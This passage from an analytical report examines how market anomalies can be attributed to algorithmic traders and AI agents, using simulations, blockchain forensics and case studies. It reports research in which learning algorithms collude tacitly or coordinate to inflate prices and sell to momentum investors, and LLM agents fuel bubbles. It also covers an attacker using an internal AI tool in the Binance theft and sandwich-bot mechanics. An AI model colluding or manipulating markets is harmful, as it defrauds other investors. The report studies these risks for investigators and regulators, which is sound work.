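*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) argues that such experiments are credible guides to real markets because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, has no information about whether it is in a laboratory. But even if the algorithm behaves the same way in both settings, the simulated market is much simpler than a real one.

The simulations differ from real markets in training time, among other things. They took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle down, which would be about three to 8,500 years at one period per second of the American trading day. Firms can train algorithms faster in simulators, as Dou and colleagues point out. But each firm's simulator would presumably rely on its own assumptions about how rivals trade, so two firms' algorithms might not trade against each other until both were in use. Collusion in the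 simulation also weakened as the number of speculators grew, and a popular share has far more than two.

Evidence from real trading is missing because, as Goldstein says, no available data show which traders use which algorithms. The closest field evidence is the German petrol-station study, in which margins rose in two-station areas only when both stations adopted pricing software. The study makes learned collusion more plausible in general, but petrol stations post their prices publicly and have few rivals, which makes it easier for them to avoid undercutting each other.

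### Planning a bubble

The same three researchers have also studied algorithms that plan ahead. The speculators in the first study learned only from the results of past trades, while these algorithms also anticipate how a trade now will change the market later. Goldstein dates the paper to 2025, and the Wharton School publicised it in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, October 2026).

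According to the abstract of Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the other traders in the market include positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. They also include arbitrageurs, who would normally trade against a mispriced asset but can do so only to a limited extent.

Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $105. The planning algorithms buy together and push the price to $112, which attracts the positive-feedback investors. The algorithms then sell to them, and the price falls back to $105. These prices are invented, but Goldstein describes this sequence. The algorithms learned to coordinate this without communicating. In slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) describes the fall as a "crash-like reversal" caused by the algorithms unwinding their positions together.

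The two kinds of collusion would leave opposite traces in the price. Speculators who hold back make the price respond too little to news, while planners make it respond too much and then reverse. A surveillance system tuned to sudden moves might catch the overreaction but would probably miss the underreaction.

An investigator who looked only at the fall could also blame the wrong traders. Positive-feedback investors sell as the price drops, so they may do much of the selling in the worst minutes. The planners' part becomes clear only from the earlier purchases, so the reconstruction has to begin before the price first rose.

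### Bubbles among language models

Those experiments used algorithms that learn from millions of trades. Ouyang and Sui put language models into a market adapted from a classic experiment with human volunteers. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded for 20 rounds after three practice rounds. Cash earned 5% interest per round. Each share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, with equal probability, for an average of 0.7. A fixed payment for each share at the end kept its fundamental value constant:

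Fundamental value = average dividend ÷ interest rate = 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14

Any price well above 14 was a bubble by construction, which an investigator can almost never say about a real share. The agents wrote plans, forecast future prices and then placed orders. In some markets all 20 agents used the same model, and in others 12 used one model and 12 used another. The study used 14 models in total.

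The agents' forecasts relied heavily on recent price changes, and the agents acted on them more consistently than human investors usually do. During bubbles, their written reasoning more often described chasing momentum or riding the bubble. Such reasoning can be a rationalisation, so the researchers also changed the agents' instructions. Prompts meant to suppress particular biases made bubbles significantly smaller, and prompts that encouraged the biases made them larger. These results are much better evidence of cause than the written reasoning, because the researchers controlled what changed.

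The design also rules out two of the four explanations. The agents did not know who the others were and had no way to make an agreement, and no news changed the share's value. That leaves some mixture of a shared model, similar habits and a common reaction to past prices. Comparing single-model markets with mixed ones can help isolate the effect of a shared model. But if all the models picked up their habits from human writing, as Ouyang and Sui suspect, a market with agents from several companies may be less diverse than it looks.

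A platform can give the same instructions to every customer's agent. If it tells them all to follow momentum, that instruction could be the common cause of a bubble even if customers choose different models. To trace the bubble, investigators would need the platform's prompts as well as the customers' own.

How far this applies to real markets is unknown. *The downside of AI for investment analysis* (Klement, 2026) discusses research by the economist Andrew Lo and colleagues on what could happen as more investors rely on generative AI. Klement says he would normally avoid writing about simulations but has no choice, because AI-driven investment does not yet make up a major share of trading.

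### What prices alone can show

Some researchers have tried to find herding by AI agents in price data. *Unsupervised Detection of Speculative Regimes and the Empirical Audit of Agentic Responsibility*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes the Agentic Regime Auditor. This system sorts trading periods into "responsible" and "speculative" states and attributes the switches between them to algorithms behaving alike.

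The system combines two standard techniques. One is a Gaussian mixture model, which sorts observations into clusters without needing labelled examples. The other is the Hurst exponent, H, which describes how price changes grow with time:

Typical price change over a period of length T ∝ T^H

If prices move randomly, the Hurst exponent, H, is 0.5, and the typical price change over a period four times as long is twice as large. If price moves tend to continue, H is higher. With H at 0.7, the typical change over the longer period would be about 2.6 times as large.

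The system was applied to Bitcoin and to SPY, the large American share fund, from 2024 to 2026. Bitcoin had a 4% probability of entering a speculative state and SPY had a 1% probability, although SPY tended to stay in that state longer. Returns in the speculative states differed statistically from those in the other states, with more extreme moves.

These results show that markets have calm and turbulent periods, but they don't connect the turbulence to AI agents. Neither technique uses information about who traded. Share prices had turbulent periods with extreme moves in 1987 and 2008, long before anyone could use a language model to trade. A simple check would be to run the same system on data from those years. If it found "agentic" states there too, the label would be wrong.

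Turbulence is common both with and without AI agents, so observing it barely changes the odds that agents were responsible (in Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1). The human volunteers in the experiment that Ouyang and Sui adapted also produced bubbles.

Prices that move together are not conclusive evidence of herding by agents. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, studied hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies over almost two years. All three had their worst hour at the same time, on 10 October 2025, with losses of 15%, 25% and 32%. This happened during a market-wide crash, and news, forced sales by traders with borrowed money, or agents with a shared model could each have produced these losses.

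Aldridge and colleagues acknowledge that public data do not label traders by type. They therefore train an artificial trader of each type, such as a manipulator or a herd follower, and calculate how actively it would trade in given market conditions. Investigators can use the results to form hypotheses about which hours to examine. But a high manipulator score means only that conditions suited a manipulator, and does not show that one was present.

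In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI agents can learn how people think while people may be unable to anticipate the agents, which could make prices even harder to interpret. Attributing an anomaly to agents requires at least some data about the agents, such as a broker's list of agent accounts. With that list, an investigator could check whether those accounts sold earlier or more heavily than others.

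### Three sellers and one crash

Even with complete records, the but-for test can fail to identify what caused an anomaly. Suppose a share crashes if at least two of three agents, A, B and C, sell, and all three sell at once. Without A, the sales by B and C would still have caused the crash. The same reasoning applies to B and to C, so under the test none of the three counts as a cause, although there would have been no crash if none of them had sold.

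The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a way to divide a joint result. It adds the participants one at a time, credits each with the change that occurs when it joins, and averages over every possible order. Here the crash happens when the second agent joins:

| Order of joining | Agent whose arrival causes the crash |
|:---:|:---:|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
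| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

Each agent causes the crash in two of the six orders, so each has a share of one third. The general formula for agent *i* is:

φᵢ = sum over every group S without *i* of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and *i*) − v(S)]

Here *n* is the number of agents, |S| is the number in group S, and v(S) is the damage if only that group had traded. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before *i*, and the second is the difference that *i* then makes. For agent A:

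| Group already present | Weight | Difference A makes | Product |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| C | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The but-for test looks only at the last row. The Shapley value also counts the situations in which A would have mattered.

Shapley shares always add up to the whole, unlike the but-for contributions of 8 and 6 points to the 8% fall described at the start of this report. The sale alone would have caused a 2% fall, and the two cancellations, counted as one participant, would have caused none on their own. The seller's Shapley share is therefore the average of 2 and 8, or 5 points, and the cancellations' share is the average of 0 and 6, or 3 points.

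That answer depends on how the investigator counts participants. If two different traders cancelled the bids, neither cancellation alone would have made the fall larger. Counting those traders separately gives each of them 2 points and reduces the seller's share from 5 to 4, although nobody's orders have changed.

This is a serious problem with AI agents, because it isn't obvious whether copies of one model are one participant or several. Suppose A and B use the same model and the investigator counts them as one. That participant can cause the crash alone, so it gets the whole share, and C's falls from a third to zero. Counting by model makes sense when looking for a faulty model, but accounts are a better unit for dividing compensation among the owners. An investigator should choose how to count before seeing whom the result favours.

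The but-for test is still useful for finding common causes. If a faulty update to a shared model made all three agents sell, there would have been no crash without the update, so the update meets the test even though no single agent does.

A Shapley share also doesn't measure blame. An agent that sold after a genuine profit warning gets the same one-third share as one that sold to start a panic. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Three agents form 8 possible groups, and 20 form more than a million. With 300, an investigator would have to estimate the shares from a random sample of the sequences in which the agents could be added.

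### Replaying the market without one agent

Finding v(S) is harder, since most of the groups never traded on their own. The obvious method is to replay the market by deleting one agent's orders from the records and running the rest through the exchange's matching rules. This works if everyone else would have placed the same orders without that agent's orders in the market.

Suppose A's sale lowers the price by 3%. B's program sells after any fall of more than 2%, so it sells too, and the price drops another 4 points. A replay without A's order still includes B's, so it shows a fall of about 4% and makes A look responsible for only 3 of the 7 points. But B would not have sold without A, so the price would not have fallen at all. The replay can also exaggerate A's effect. If C had planned to sell but held back because A had already lowered the price, C would have sold in A's absence, but the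 replay leaves out C's order.

The same problem arises with learning algorithms. Dou and colleagues forced one algorithm to trade too much in one period, and both algorithms traded aggressively in the next. Deleting the first large order from the record would leave in place the aggressive trading it provoked, so the replay would show two programs competing fiercely for no apparent reason.

A useful replay needs a model of how everyone else would have reacted. For a fixed-rule program, the code may be enough. For a learning algorithm, the investigator also needs the version that was running and everything it had learned by that moment, because a copy that kept training afterwards may react differently. Goldstein emphasises that testing each algorithm separately isn't enough, because each one adapts to an environment made up of the others. The investigator would have to run the algorithms together,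 and since they may belong to competing firms, probably only a regulator could obtain them all.

When the agents are language models, the replay gives probabilities. Suppose each of the three agents independently sells in 80% of reruns. The chance that at least two sell is about 90% with all three present and 64% without A, so A added about 26 percentage points to the risk of a crash. The earlier result that the crash would have happened without A still holds, because B and C both sold that day, while the 26 points measure the risk beforehand.

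This calculation changes when the agents share a model. If all three always misread the same headline together, the chance of a crash is 80% with or without A. The same is true of the other two agents, so each owner could truthfully say that their own agent added nothing to the risk.

### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank of England has become more specific about these risks over the past year. According to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. He named herding as a potential risk and said the Bank's job was to monitor how the technology developed.

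The committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this in a letter that lawmakers published in April 2026. It said it was running scenario analyses and simulations, with tests that would focus on herding (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)).

In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June that agents which respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. The Bank was working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The answer would also help with attribution, because investigators would know which settings to ask a firm about.

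By November, Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the Financial Policy Committee's November assessment also examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. These warnings concern what agents could do as their use spreads, so they do not conflict with Hall's earlier testimony, and they are not evidence that agents have already caused an anomaly.

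Breeden also raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A market-wide halt would not require anyone to identify the agents first, but it would also stop everyone else, including the buyers who might have ended the fall. A narrower switch that stopped only the agents using a faulty model would avoid this, but an exchange could not operate it using today's order records.

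## Tracing automated traders on blockchains

An exchange can see which accounts sold during a crash, but outsiders usually cannot. Public blockchains are the exception, because anyone can download the full ledger, which many computers keep in identical copies. Investigators can use it to answer the first attribution question, which account acted, almost perfectly, if an anonymous string of characters counts as an account. The ledger also provides good evidence of some automated strategies and occasionally enough to establish what caused a loss. It provides much weaker evidence of who controlled the account, and almost none of whether an AI agent was trading.

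### What the ledger contains

Much of this research covers Ethereum, a blockchain that adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. Each transaction shows the address that sent it, the amount, the fee, its position in the block and any smart contract it used. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain, and many exchanges on Ethereum consist almost entirely of these programs. The compiled code is public, so an investigator can rerun it and get the same result, which is rarely possible with a bank's trading program.

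Blockchain ledgers don't record the names of wallet owners. Zwang, Somin and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Detecting Bot Activity in the Ethereum Blockchain Network* that anyone can open new wallets for free, and that many wallets therefore belong to the same owners. The ledger also omits transactions that were withdrawn or replaced before they entered a block, so it lacks much of the evidence that spoofing cases depend on.

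Blockchains also omit most trading inside exchanges run by large companies, such as Binance or Coinbase. The company holds its customers' coins in its own wallets and records their trades in a private database. The blockchain shows deposits and withdrawals but not the thousands of trades that may have happened in between. Even when a trade appears on the blockchain, the record doesn't include the sender's reason for making it.

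### Working out which addresses belong together

Suppose 40 addresses sell the same token within a minute. Before asking why 40 traders acted alike, an investigator needs to know whether there were 40 traders. Address clustering groups addresses that probably have the same owner, and it relies mainly on four clues:

1. **Shared inputs.** A Bitcoin payment can spend coins from several addresses, each of which needs its own digital signature. If one payment spends from A and B, and another from B and C, the same owner probably holds the keys to all three. An ordinary Ethereum transaction has only one sender, so this clue is little use there.
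2. **Funding source.** A new Ethereum address needs some ether, the network's currency, to pay its first fee. If one address supplied it to all 40 sellers, they may be a single operation.
3. **Deposit addresses.** Exchanges typically give each customer a personal address for deposits. Two sellers that send their proceeds to the same deposit address probably belong to one customer, and the exchange should know that customer's name.
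4. **Timing.** If one address sends out 500 ether and another receives slightly less a minute later on a different blockchain, the two may be ends of the same transfer.

Each clue has innocent explanations. Some Bitcoin users deliberately combine their payments with strangers' to protect their privacy, so the first clue fails for them. An exchange's withdrawal wallet may supply the first ether to thousands of unrelated customers, so the investigator has to recognise and ignore such wallets.

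Timing is the weakest of the four. After hackers stole $1.5 billion of Ethereum from the exchange Bybit in 2025, analysts linked more than half of it to five accounts at Binance. The Asia Business Daily's *Evidence Suggests Binance Involved in Laundering Over 1 Trillion Won* reported that activity in the five accounts surged at the same time as activity at a service the thieves used to swap coins. The head of ChainArgos, a tracing firm, said the stolen coins were the only plausible source of so much trading, but nobody had confirmed who owned the accounts.

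### Errors and the courts

A rule with a low error rate can produce a badly wrong cluster of addresses. *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2013) tested a rule for identifying change addresses, the fresh addresses that usually receive the remainder when somebody spends part of a Bitcoin balance. The first version had an estimated error rate of about 13%, which refinements cut to 0.17%. The refined rule still produced a cluster of 1.6 million addresses that merged Mt. Gox, then a leading Bitcoin exchange, with the drug market Silk Road.

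A single false link joins everything on either side of it into one cluster. If a cluster depends on 1,000 links, each with an independent 0.17% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 0.9983¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. An investigator should therefore check which links connect the suspect to the rest of the cluster and how strong those links are.

Commercial tracing firms combine such rules with private information, which makes their accuracy hard for outsiders to check. An American court considered this problem in the case of Roman Sterlingov, who was accused of running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' coins to hide their origin. The defence objected to clustering evidence from the analytics firm Chainalysis, partly because the firm's witness knew of no scientific study of its software's error rate. Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence in 2024 and left the defence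 to challenge it at trial. The jury convicted Sterlingov.

The ruling allows a jury to hear such evidence, but it does not establish an error rate. Clustering that was reliable for a large Bitcoin service may not be reliable for 40 Ethereum addresses linked by timing.

### A sandwich trade

An investigator can often recognise an automated strategy without knowing who owns the address. The clearest example is the sandwich trade, in which a bot buys just before a customer's purchase and sells just after it.

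Many blockchain exchanges have no order book. Customers trade with a pool that holds two assets, and the contract sets the price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant:

tokens in the pool × dollars in the pool = k

Suppose a pool holds 100,000 tokens and $1,000,000 in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The price starts at $10, and k is 100 billion. A customer wants to spend $20,000, which would raise the dollars to $1,020,000. Leaving out fees, the pool would keep 100 billion ÷ 1,020,000 = 98,039 tokens, and the customer would receive the other 1,961. The customer sets a limit of 2%, which cancels the purchase if it would deliver fewer than about 1,921.6 tokens.

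The order then waits in a public queue. A bot sees it there and pays to place its own trades on either side:

| Position in block | Trade | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool |
|:---:|:---|---:|---:|
| | Before the trades | 1,000,000 | 100,000.0 |
| 14 | Bot spends $10,000 and receives 990.1 tokens | 1,010,000 | 99,009.9 |
| 15 | Customer spends $20,000 and receives 1,922.5 tokens | 1,030,000 | 97,087.4 |
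| 16 | Bot sells its 990.1 tokens for $10,398 | 1,019,602 | 98,077.5 |

The bot makes $398 before fees. A typical 0.3% exchange fee would take about $61 of that, and the bot also has to pay for its places in the block. The customer receives 38 fewer tokens than expected.

The order of the trades is strong evidence of a program. A person could hardly notice a waiting purchase, calculate a response and place trades before and after it within 12 seconds, let alone hundreds of times a day. The bot also spent close to the most it could without making the customer's purchase fail, which suggests that software calculated the amount from the customer's limit. If the bot had spent $10,500, the customer would have been due only 1,920.6 tokens and the purchase would have failed, leaving the bot with tokens it could not sell at a profit.

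The but-for test also works unusually well here, because the customer had already signed the transaction and could not react to the bot. Rerunning the contract without the bot's first purchase shows that the bot cost the customer exactly 38 tokens. The method is less reliable for later blocks, because traders who saw a different price might have acted differently.

### Classifying addresses as bots

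Most automated trading does not leave such a distinctive sequence. In *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain*, Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer (2024) tried to recognise bots of all kinds from their transaction history. They took all 270 addresses that sent a transaction in two consecutive blocks in September 2022. Two people independently labelled each address as human or bot, and a third settled the 31 disagreements, giving 133 humans and 137 bots.

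The researchers then calculated 83 features from about two weeks of each address's activity. One was "sleepiness", the average of the longest gaps between transactions in each two-day period. A person who sleeps eight hours a night should score at least eight hours, while a program that trades around the clock could score a few minutes. Other useful features included the highest fee the address had offered and how evenly its transactions were spread over the hours of the day.

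The best classifier labeled 83% of addresses correctly, compared with 51% for calling every address a bot. Its recall was 77% and its precision 87%, so it would find about 105 of the 137 bots and wrongly flag about 16 of the 133 humans. With only 270 addresses in the sample, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 77% to 88%.

The 83% measures agreement with people who labelled each address after looking at graphs and statistics of its activity. If they took round-the-clock trading as a sign of a bot, the classifier could score well by learning that assumption. Half the sample were bots, and by Bayes' rule a flag would be less reliable where bots are rarer.

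The label "bot" is broad even when it is correct. Niedermayer and colleagues count an address as a bot if a program has sent even one transaction from it without human oversight. Many of the bots they found were wallets that exchanges use to handle customers' deposits and withdrawals, which have no trading strategy.

In a second test, the researchers tried to separate three kinds of trading bot from other addresses, using 111 of each. The classifier recognised 93% of the bots that specialise in liquidations (forced sales of a borrower's assets), but only 68% of sandwich bots. It also mislabelled 17% of the other addresses as sandwich bots. The classifier used each address's overall statistics, not the sequence of buying, waiting for the victim and selling that makes individual sandwich trades easy to recognise. The labels came from MEV-inspect, a program with written rules for finding such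 sequences, so an investigator looking for sandwich bots would do better to use those rules directly.

### Trades that change nothing

Wash trading means buying from oneself, usually to make a market look busier than it is. Clustering can expose it on a blockchain. If a token passes from A to B to C and back to A at similar prices, and all three addresses received their first ether from the same place, the volume is probably fake. Researchers can't follow trades this way inside a private exchange, so they have looked for statistical traces instead.

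The best-known study is *Crypto Wash Trading* (2023), by Lin William Cong, Xi Li and colleagues, who examined 29 exchanges. One of their tests uses Benford's law, according to which the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers are unevenly distributed:

P(first digit is d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30.1% of trade sizes should therefore start with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. A chi-squared test measures the difference between these expectations and the real counts:

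χ² = sum over the nine digits of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

If a program invented 1,000 trades with sizes drawn evenly from 100 to 999, about 111 would start with each digit from 1 to 9. Benford's law predicts that 301 would start with 1 and 46 with 9. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the actual counts are from the predicted ones, would be about 402. If the sizes followed Benford's law, it would exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time.

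Cong and colleagues also looked for round numbers, which people favour and a program generating fake trades may not. Trading on the regulated exchanges had the expected patterns, but many unregulated exchanges failed the tests. The researchers estimated that wash trades averaged more than 70% of reported volume on the unregulated exchanges.

These tests work better for assessing a whole exchange than for identifying a culprit. They can also give false alarms when honest programs follow simple instructions. If thousands of customers tell their agents to buy $100 of a coin whenever it dips, far more trade sizes will start with 1 than Benford's law predicts, although every purchase is real. A wash trader could also program fake trades to follow the law. Niedermayer and colleagues used both measures as features of individual addresses, but neither was among the five most influential features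 in their classifier.

### The liquidations of October 2025

Crypto traders often blame bots for the crash of 10 October 2025, which came just after President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Three cryptocurrencies tracked by Aldridge and colleagues lost 15%, 25% and 32% in one hour. Within a day, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions held by about 1.6 million traders, according to the data company CoinGlass.

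Bots were certainly involved in one sense. A trader who puts up $1,000 to hold a $5,000 position loses the full $1,000 if the price falls 20%, so the exchange's software closes the position shortly before that point. The sale lowers the price further and can force the next trader's position to close. At this level of leverage, a trader could have survived the 15% loss but not the other two. Much of the selling therefore came from fixed-rule programs that the exchanges ran themselves, and those programs worked as designed.

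The data are less useful for finding where the damage started. Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own public blockchain, accounted for about $10 billion of the reported total. But CoinGlass warned that Binance published no more than one liquidation a second, so the true total was probably higher and Hyperliquid's share of it lower. An exchange with complete public records can look like the centre of a crash just because its competitors' records are incomplete.

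Timing casts doubt on some traders' claim that the fall of USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, caused the wider crash. USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance, which said the market had reached its lowest point at about 21:20 UTC and the worst of the token's fall came after 21:36. If so, USDe's collapse could have caused further liquidations but not the crash that preceded it. Binance had an interest in this conclusion, since the fall had happened on its exchange, and it paid customers about $283 million in compensation.

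Trading firms' programs may also have stopped buying, as some did in 2010. Proving that would take order-book records with account names, which only the exchanges have. The data support a more ordinary explanation, that news started the selling and automatic liquidations made it much worse. Public data do not show which traders were AI agents, so there is no good basis for attributing any of the fall to them.

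### A trap for sandwich bots

In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, both MIT graduates, took $25 million from the operators of sandwich bots in 12 seconds. They used purchases of little-traded tokens as bait, and the bots bought the tokens first to resell them at a profit.

The rest of the plan depended on how Ethereum assembles its blocks. Computers called validators take turns adding blocks. An intermediary called a relay normally keeps a block's contents secret until the validator has committed to it, because a validator that saw the bots' trades early could exploit them. The brothers controlled the validator for this block. They obtained the block's contents from the relay, replaced their bait purchases with sales, and left the bots holding tokens that were almost impossible to resell.

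Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. The jury could not agree on a verdict after a three-week trial in 2025. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026, which spares them a retrial, according to 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Wire fraud requires deception, and she found that the brothers had not lied in carrying out the plan.

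The brothers' validator had sent the relay a block header (a summary of the block) with false entries, which counted against that finding. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, explains that the case depended on a bug in the relay, and that the false entries did not affect how the relay behaved. This resembles a but-for test applied to a lie. If the relay would have behaved the same way without the false entries, it did not release anything because of them.

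The record showed which trades had taken the money, and the brothers defended their conduct as legitimate competition in an unregulated market. Prosecutors lost because the conduct did not fit the offences they had charged, not because of attribution. Clarke expressly left open whether the conduct was ethical or broke some other law, so the acquittal does not make every trap for a trading bot legal.

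### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. TRM Labs, which sells blockchain tracing, says in *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* that the evidence points to a compromise of the systems that sign transfers from Binance's internet-connected wallets. If that is right, the signatures were valid and the blockchain would show Binance sending the money, so an investigator who stopped at the first attribution question would have named Binance, the victim.

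AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), which gives the sum in Singapore dollars, reports the company's own account of how somebody else gained control. By that account, the attack began in June, when an employee on the wallet team downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. In September another engineer went through a fake job interview and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October the attacker used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers. Nine days later the attacker ran a malicious script from one of those computers. The first withdrawals included 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, which left five wallets in four minutes.

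The attacker was using Binance's own AI tool, so even its complete output and the identity of the model that produced it would lead investigators only to Binance's software. To find out who was controlling the tool, they would need login records, the instructions it received and data from the compromised computers. The published account doesn't establish how much the tool decided for itself. It may have planned part of the intrusion or only carried out a few commands.

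The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft within days. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reported that the FBI's statement linked the theft to a long-running campaign known as TraderTraitor and asked companies to block a list of addresses. North Korea rejected the accusation. The list helps others trace the money, but an address cannot show which country its owner works for, so the FBI's claim has to rest on other evidence.

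Some people had reached the same conclusion before there was much evidence. White (2026), in *It's always North Korea*, recalls calling North Korean involvement "very likely" within hours, before blockchain analysts had begun to comment, because North Korea was behind almost every crypto theft of this size. That was a reasonable first guess, since Chainalysis attributes nearly 90% of 2026's losses from crypto hacks to the country. But this figure depends on earlier attributions. If analysts made some of those partly because the thefts were large, using the figure to attribute the next large theft would be circular.

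Identifying the thief would not identify everyone who handled the money afterwards. Elliptic, another tracing firm, counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains, with funds reaching a new wallet every 25 seconds. At that rate, 12,000 wallets would take about three and a half days, which fits the time between the theft and the report. In *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, argues that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers. He says people who think they are watching North Korea move the coins are watching the launderers.

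If Barnhart is right, a clustering method could correctly group all 12,000 wallets and still lead investigators to the wrong organisation. The software that moved the coins would belong to a different group from the stolen keys, and nothing on the blockchain would show when control changed hands.

### AI agent or scripted bot?

Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, said that the laundering was "on autopilot", but that it was probably automated with human oversight and not done by an AI agent. He may well be right, since a simple script can split funds and forward them every 25 seconds. But the regular timing alone does not rule out an AI agent, because the trading agents that Barton and colleagues studied also ran on timers, and an agent could write such a script and leave it running.

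An ordinary Ethereum transaction records what a trader did but not how it reached the decision, so it doesn't show whether the trader was an AI agent. *The AI Agent Revolution in Crypto* (Fodouop and Ndiaye, 2025) describes Terminal of Truths, an AI agent that had its own wallet and promoted a cryptocurrency to its followers on social media. People knew about the AI from its posts and the publicity around it. Its transfers would have looked the same if they had come from a person's wallet.

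Public contract code can sometimes show that a particular trade followed a fixed rule, such as selling when the price fell below $9.50, but not whether a person or an agent wrote the contract. Most decisions happen outside the blockchain, where a program chooses a trade and sends only the signed order.

Speed can help distinguish language-model agents from conventional software in a few cases. An agent that waited for a model's answer before every sandwich trade would struggle against bots that react in milliseconds, so conventional software probably placed the trades in a successful sandwich. Speed doesn't help with a purchase that could have waited an hour. Flexible behaviour is not much better evidence, because a script can include random delays and choose between several prepared routes.

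Agents may also make it harder to trace a transaction to a person. Fodouop and Ndiaye warn that agents can create other agents, until it becomes impractical to find the people behind the first one. They want regulators to develop ways of identifying agents and those responsible for them while preserving the privacy that blockchain users expect. Owners can already list their agents in a public registry, but criminals have little reason to do so.

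For now, the better evidence is outside the blockchain. TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* says that blockchain analysis can help show who controlled a wallet, but that investigators may need server logs and cloud records to establish who configured the agent. TRM Labs has a commercial interest in promoting blockchain tracing, which makes its admission that investigators may need other records more persuasive. Those records may not survive. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said that the attacker had used a self-destruct mechanism to erase tools and traces, though the transfers themselves remain publicly visible on the blockchain.

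## Logs and identity credentials for AI agents

Internal records are the best evidence of what kind of decision-maker chose an order, and often of why. Order books and blockchains cannot explain a program's decision in this way. Identity credentials, which are signed digital statements linking an agent to a person, help establish who controlled the account and who is responsible. The 2012 losses at the trading firm Knight Capital show how precisely investigators can explain what happened when the program follows fixed rules and they have access to the firm's internal records.

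### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012 Knight sent millions of unintended orders to American stock exchanges in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, the agency traced the loss to Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market:

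1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left the code in place.
2. In 2005 it moved the part of the code that counted how many shares had already traded. Without that count Power Peg could not tell when an order was complete, but nobody retested it.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The setting that had once switched on Power Peg would now switch on the new code. A technician missed one server.
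4. On 1 August seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders for customers whose orders had already been filled.

Knight made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, an average of almost 19,000 per order. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight did more than half of the trading, which is strong evidence that its orders caused the moves.

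Knight's staff had much more trouble finding the fault that morning. The unwanted shares piled up in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares came from. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg there too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

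The SEC did not list the evidence behind each finding, but its finding that one server in eight was running old code must have relied on information from inside the firm, because order books don't show this. The SEC established it even though Knight had no written procedures for installing code on this router. It helped that Power Peg followed fixed rules, so anyone with the old code could work out what it would do. The SEC did not need to prove intent. Knight paid $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their connections to exchanges.

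### The plan to inspect trading code

The CFTC later tried to guarantee its own access to such code in the futures markets. Its proposed Regulation AT (2015) would have required many automated trading firms to keep their source code in a repository and let the CFTC and the Department of Justice inspect it without a subpoena. Firms objected that the code was a trade secret and that a government agency might leak it. A revised version in 2016 required either a subpoena or the commissioners' approval for each request, but opposition continued. The CFTC abandoned the plan in 2020 and proposed broad principles for exchanges instead.

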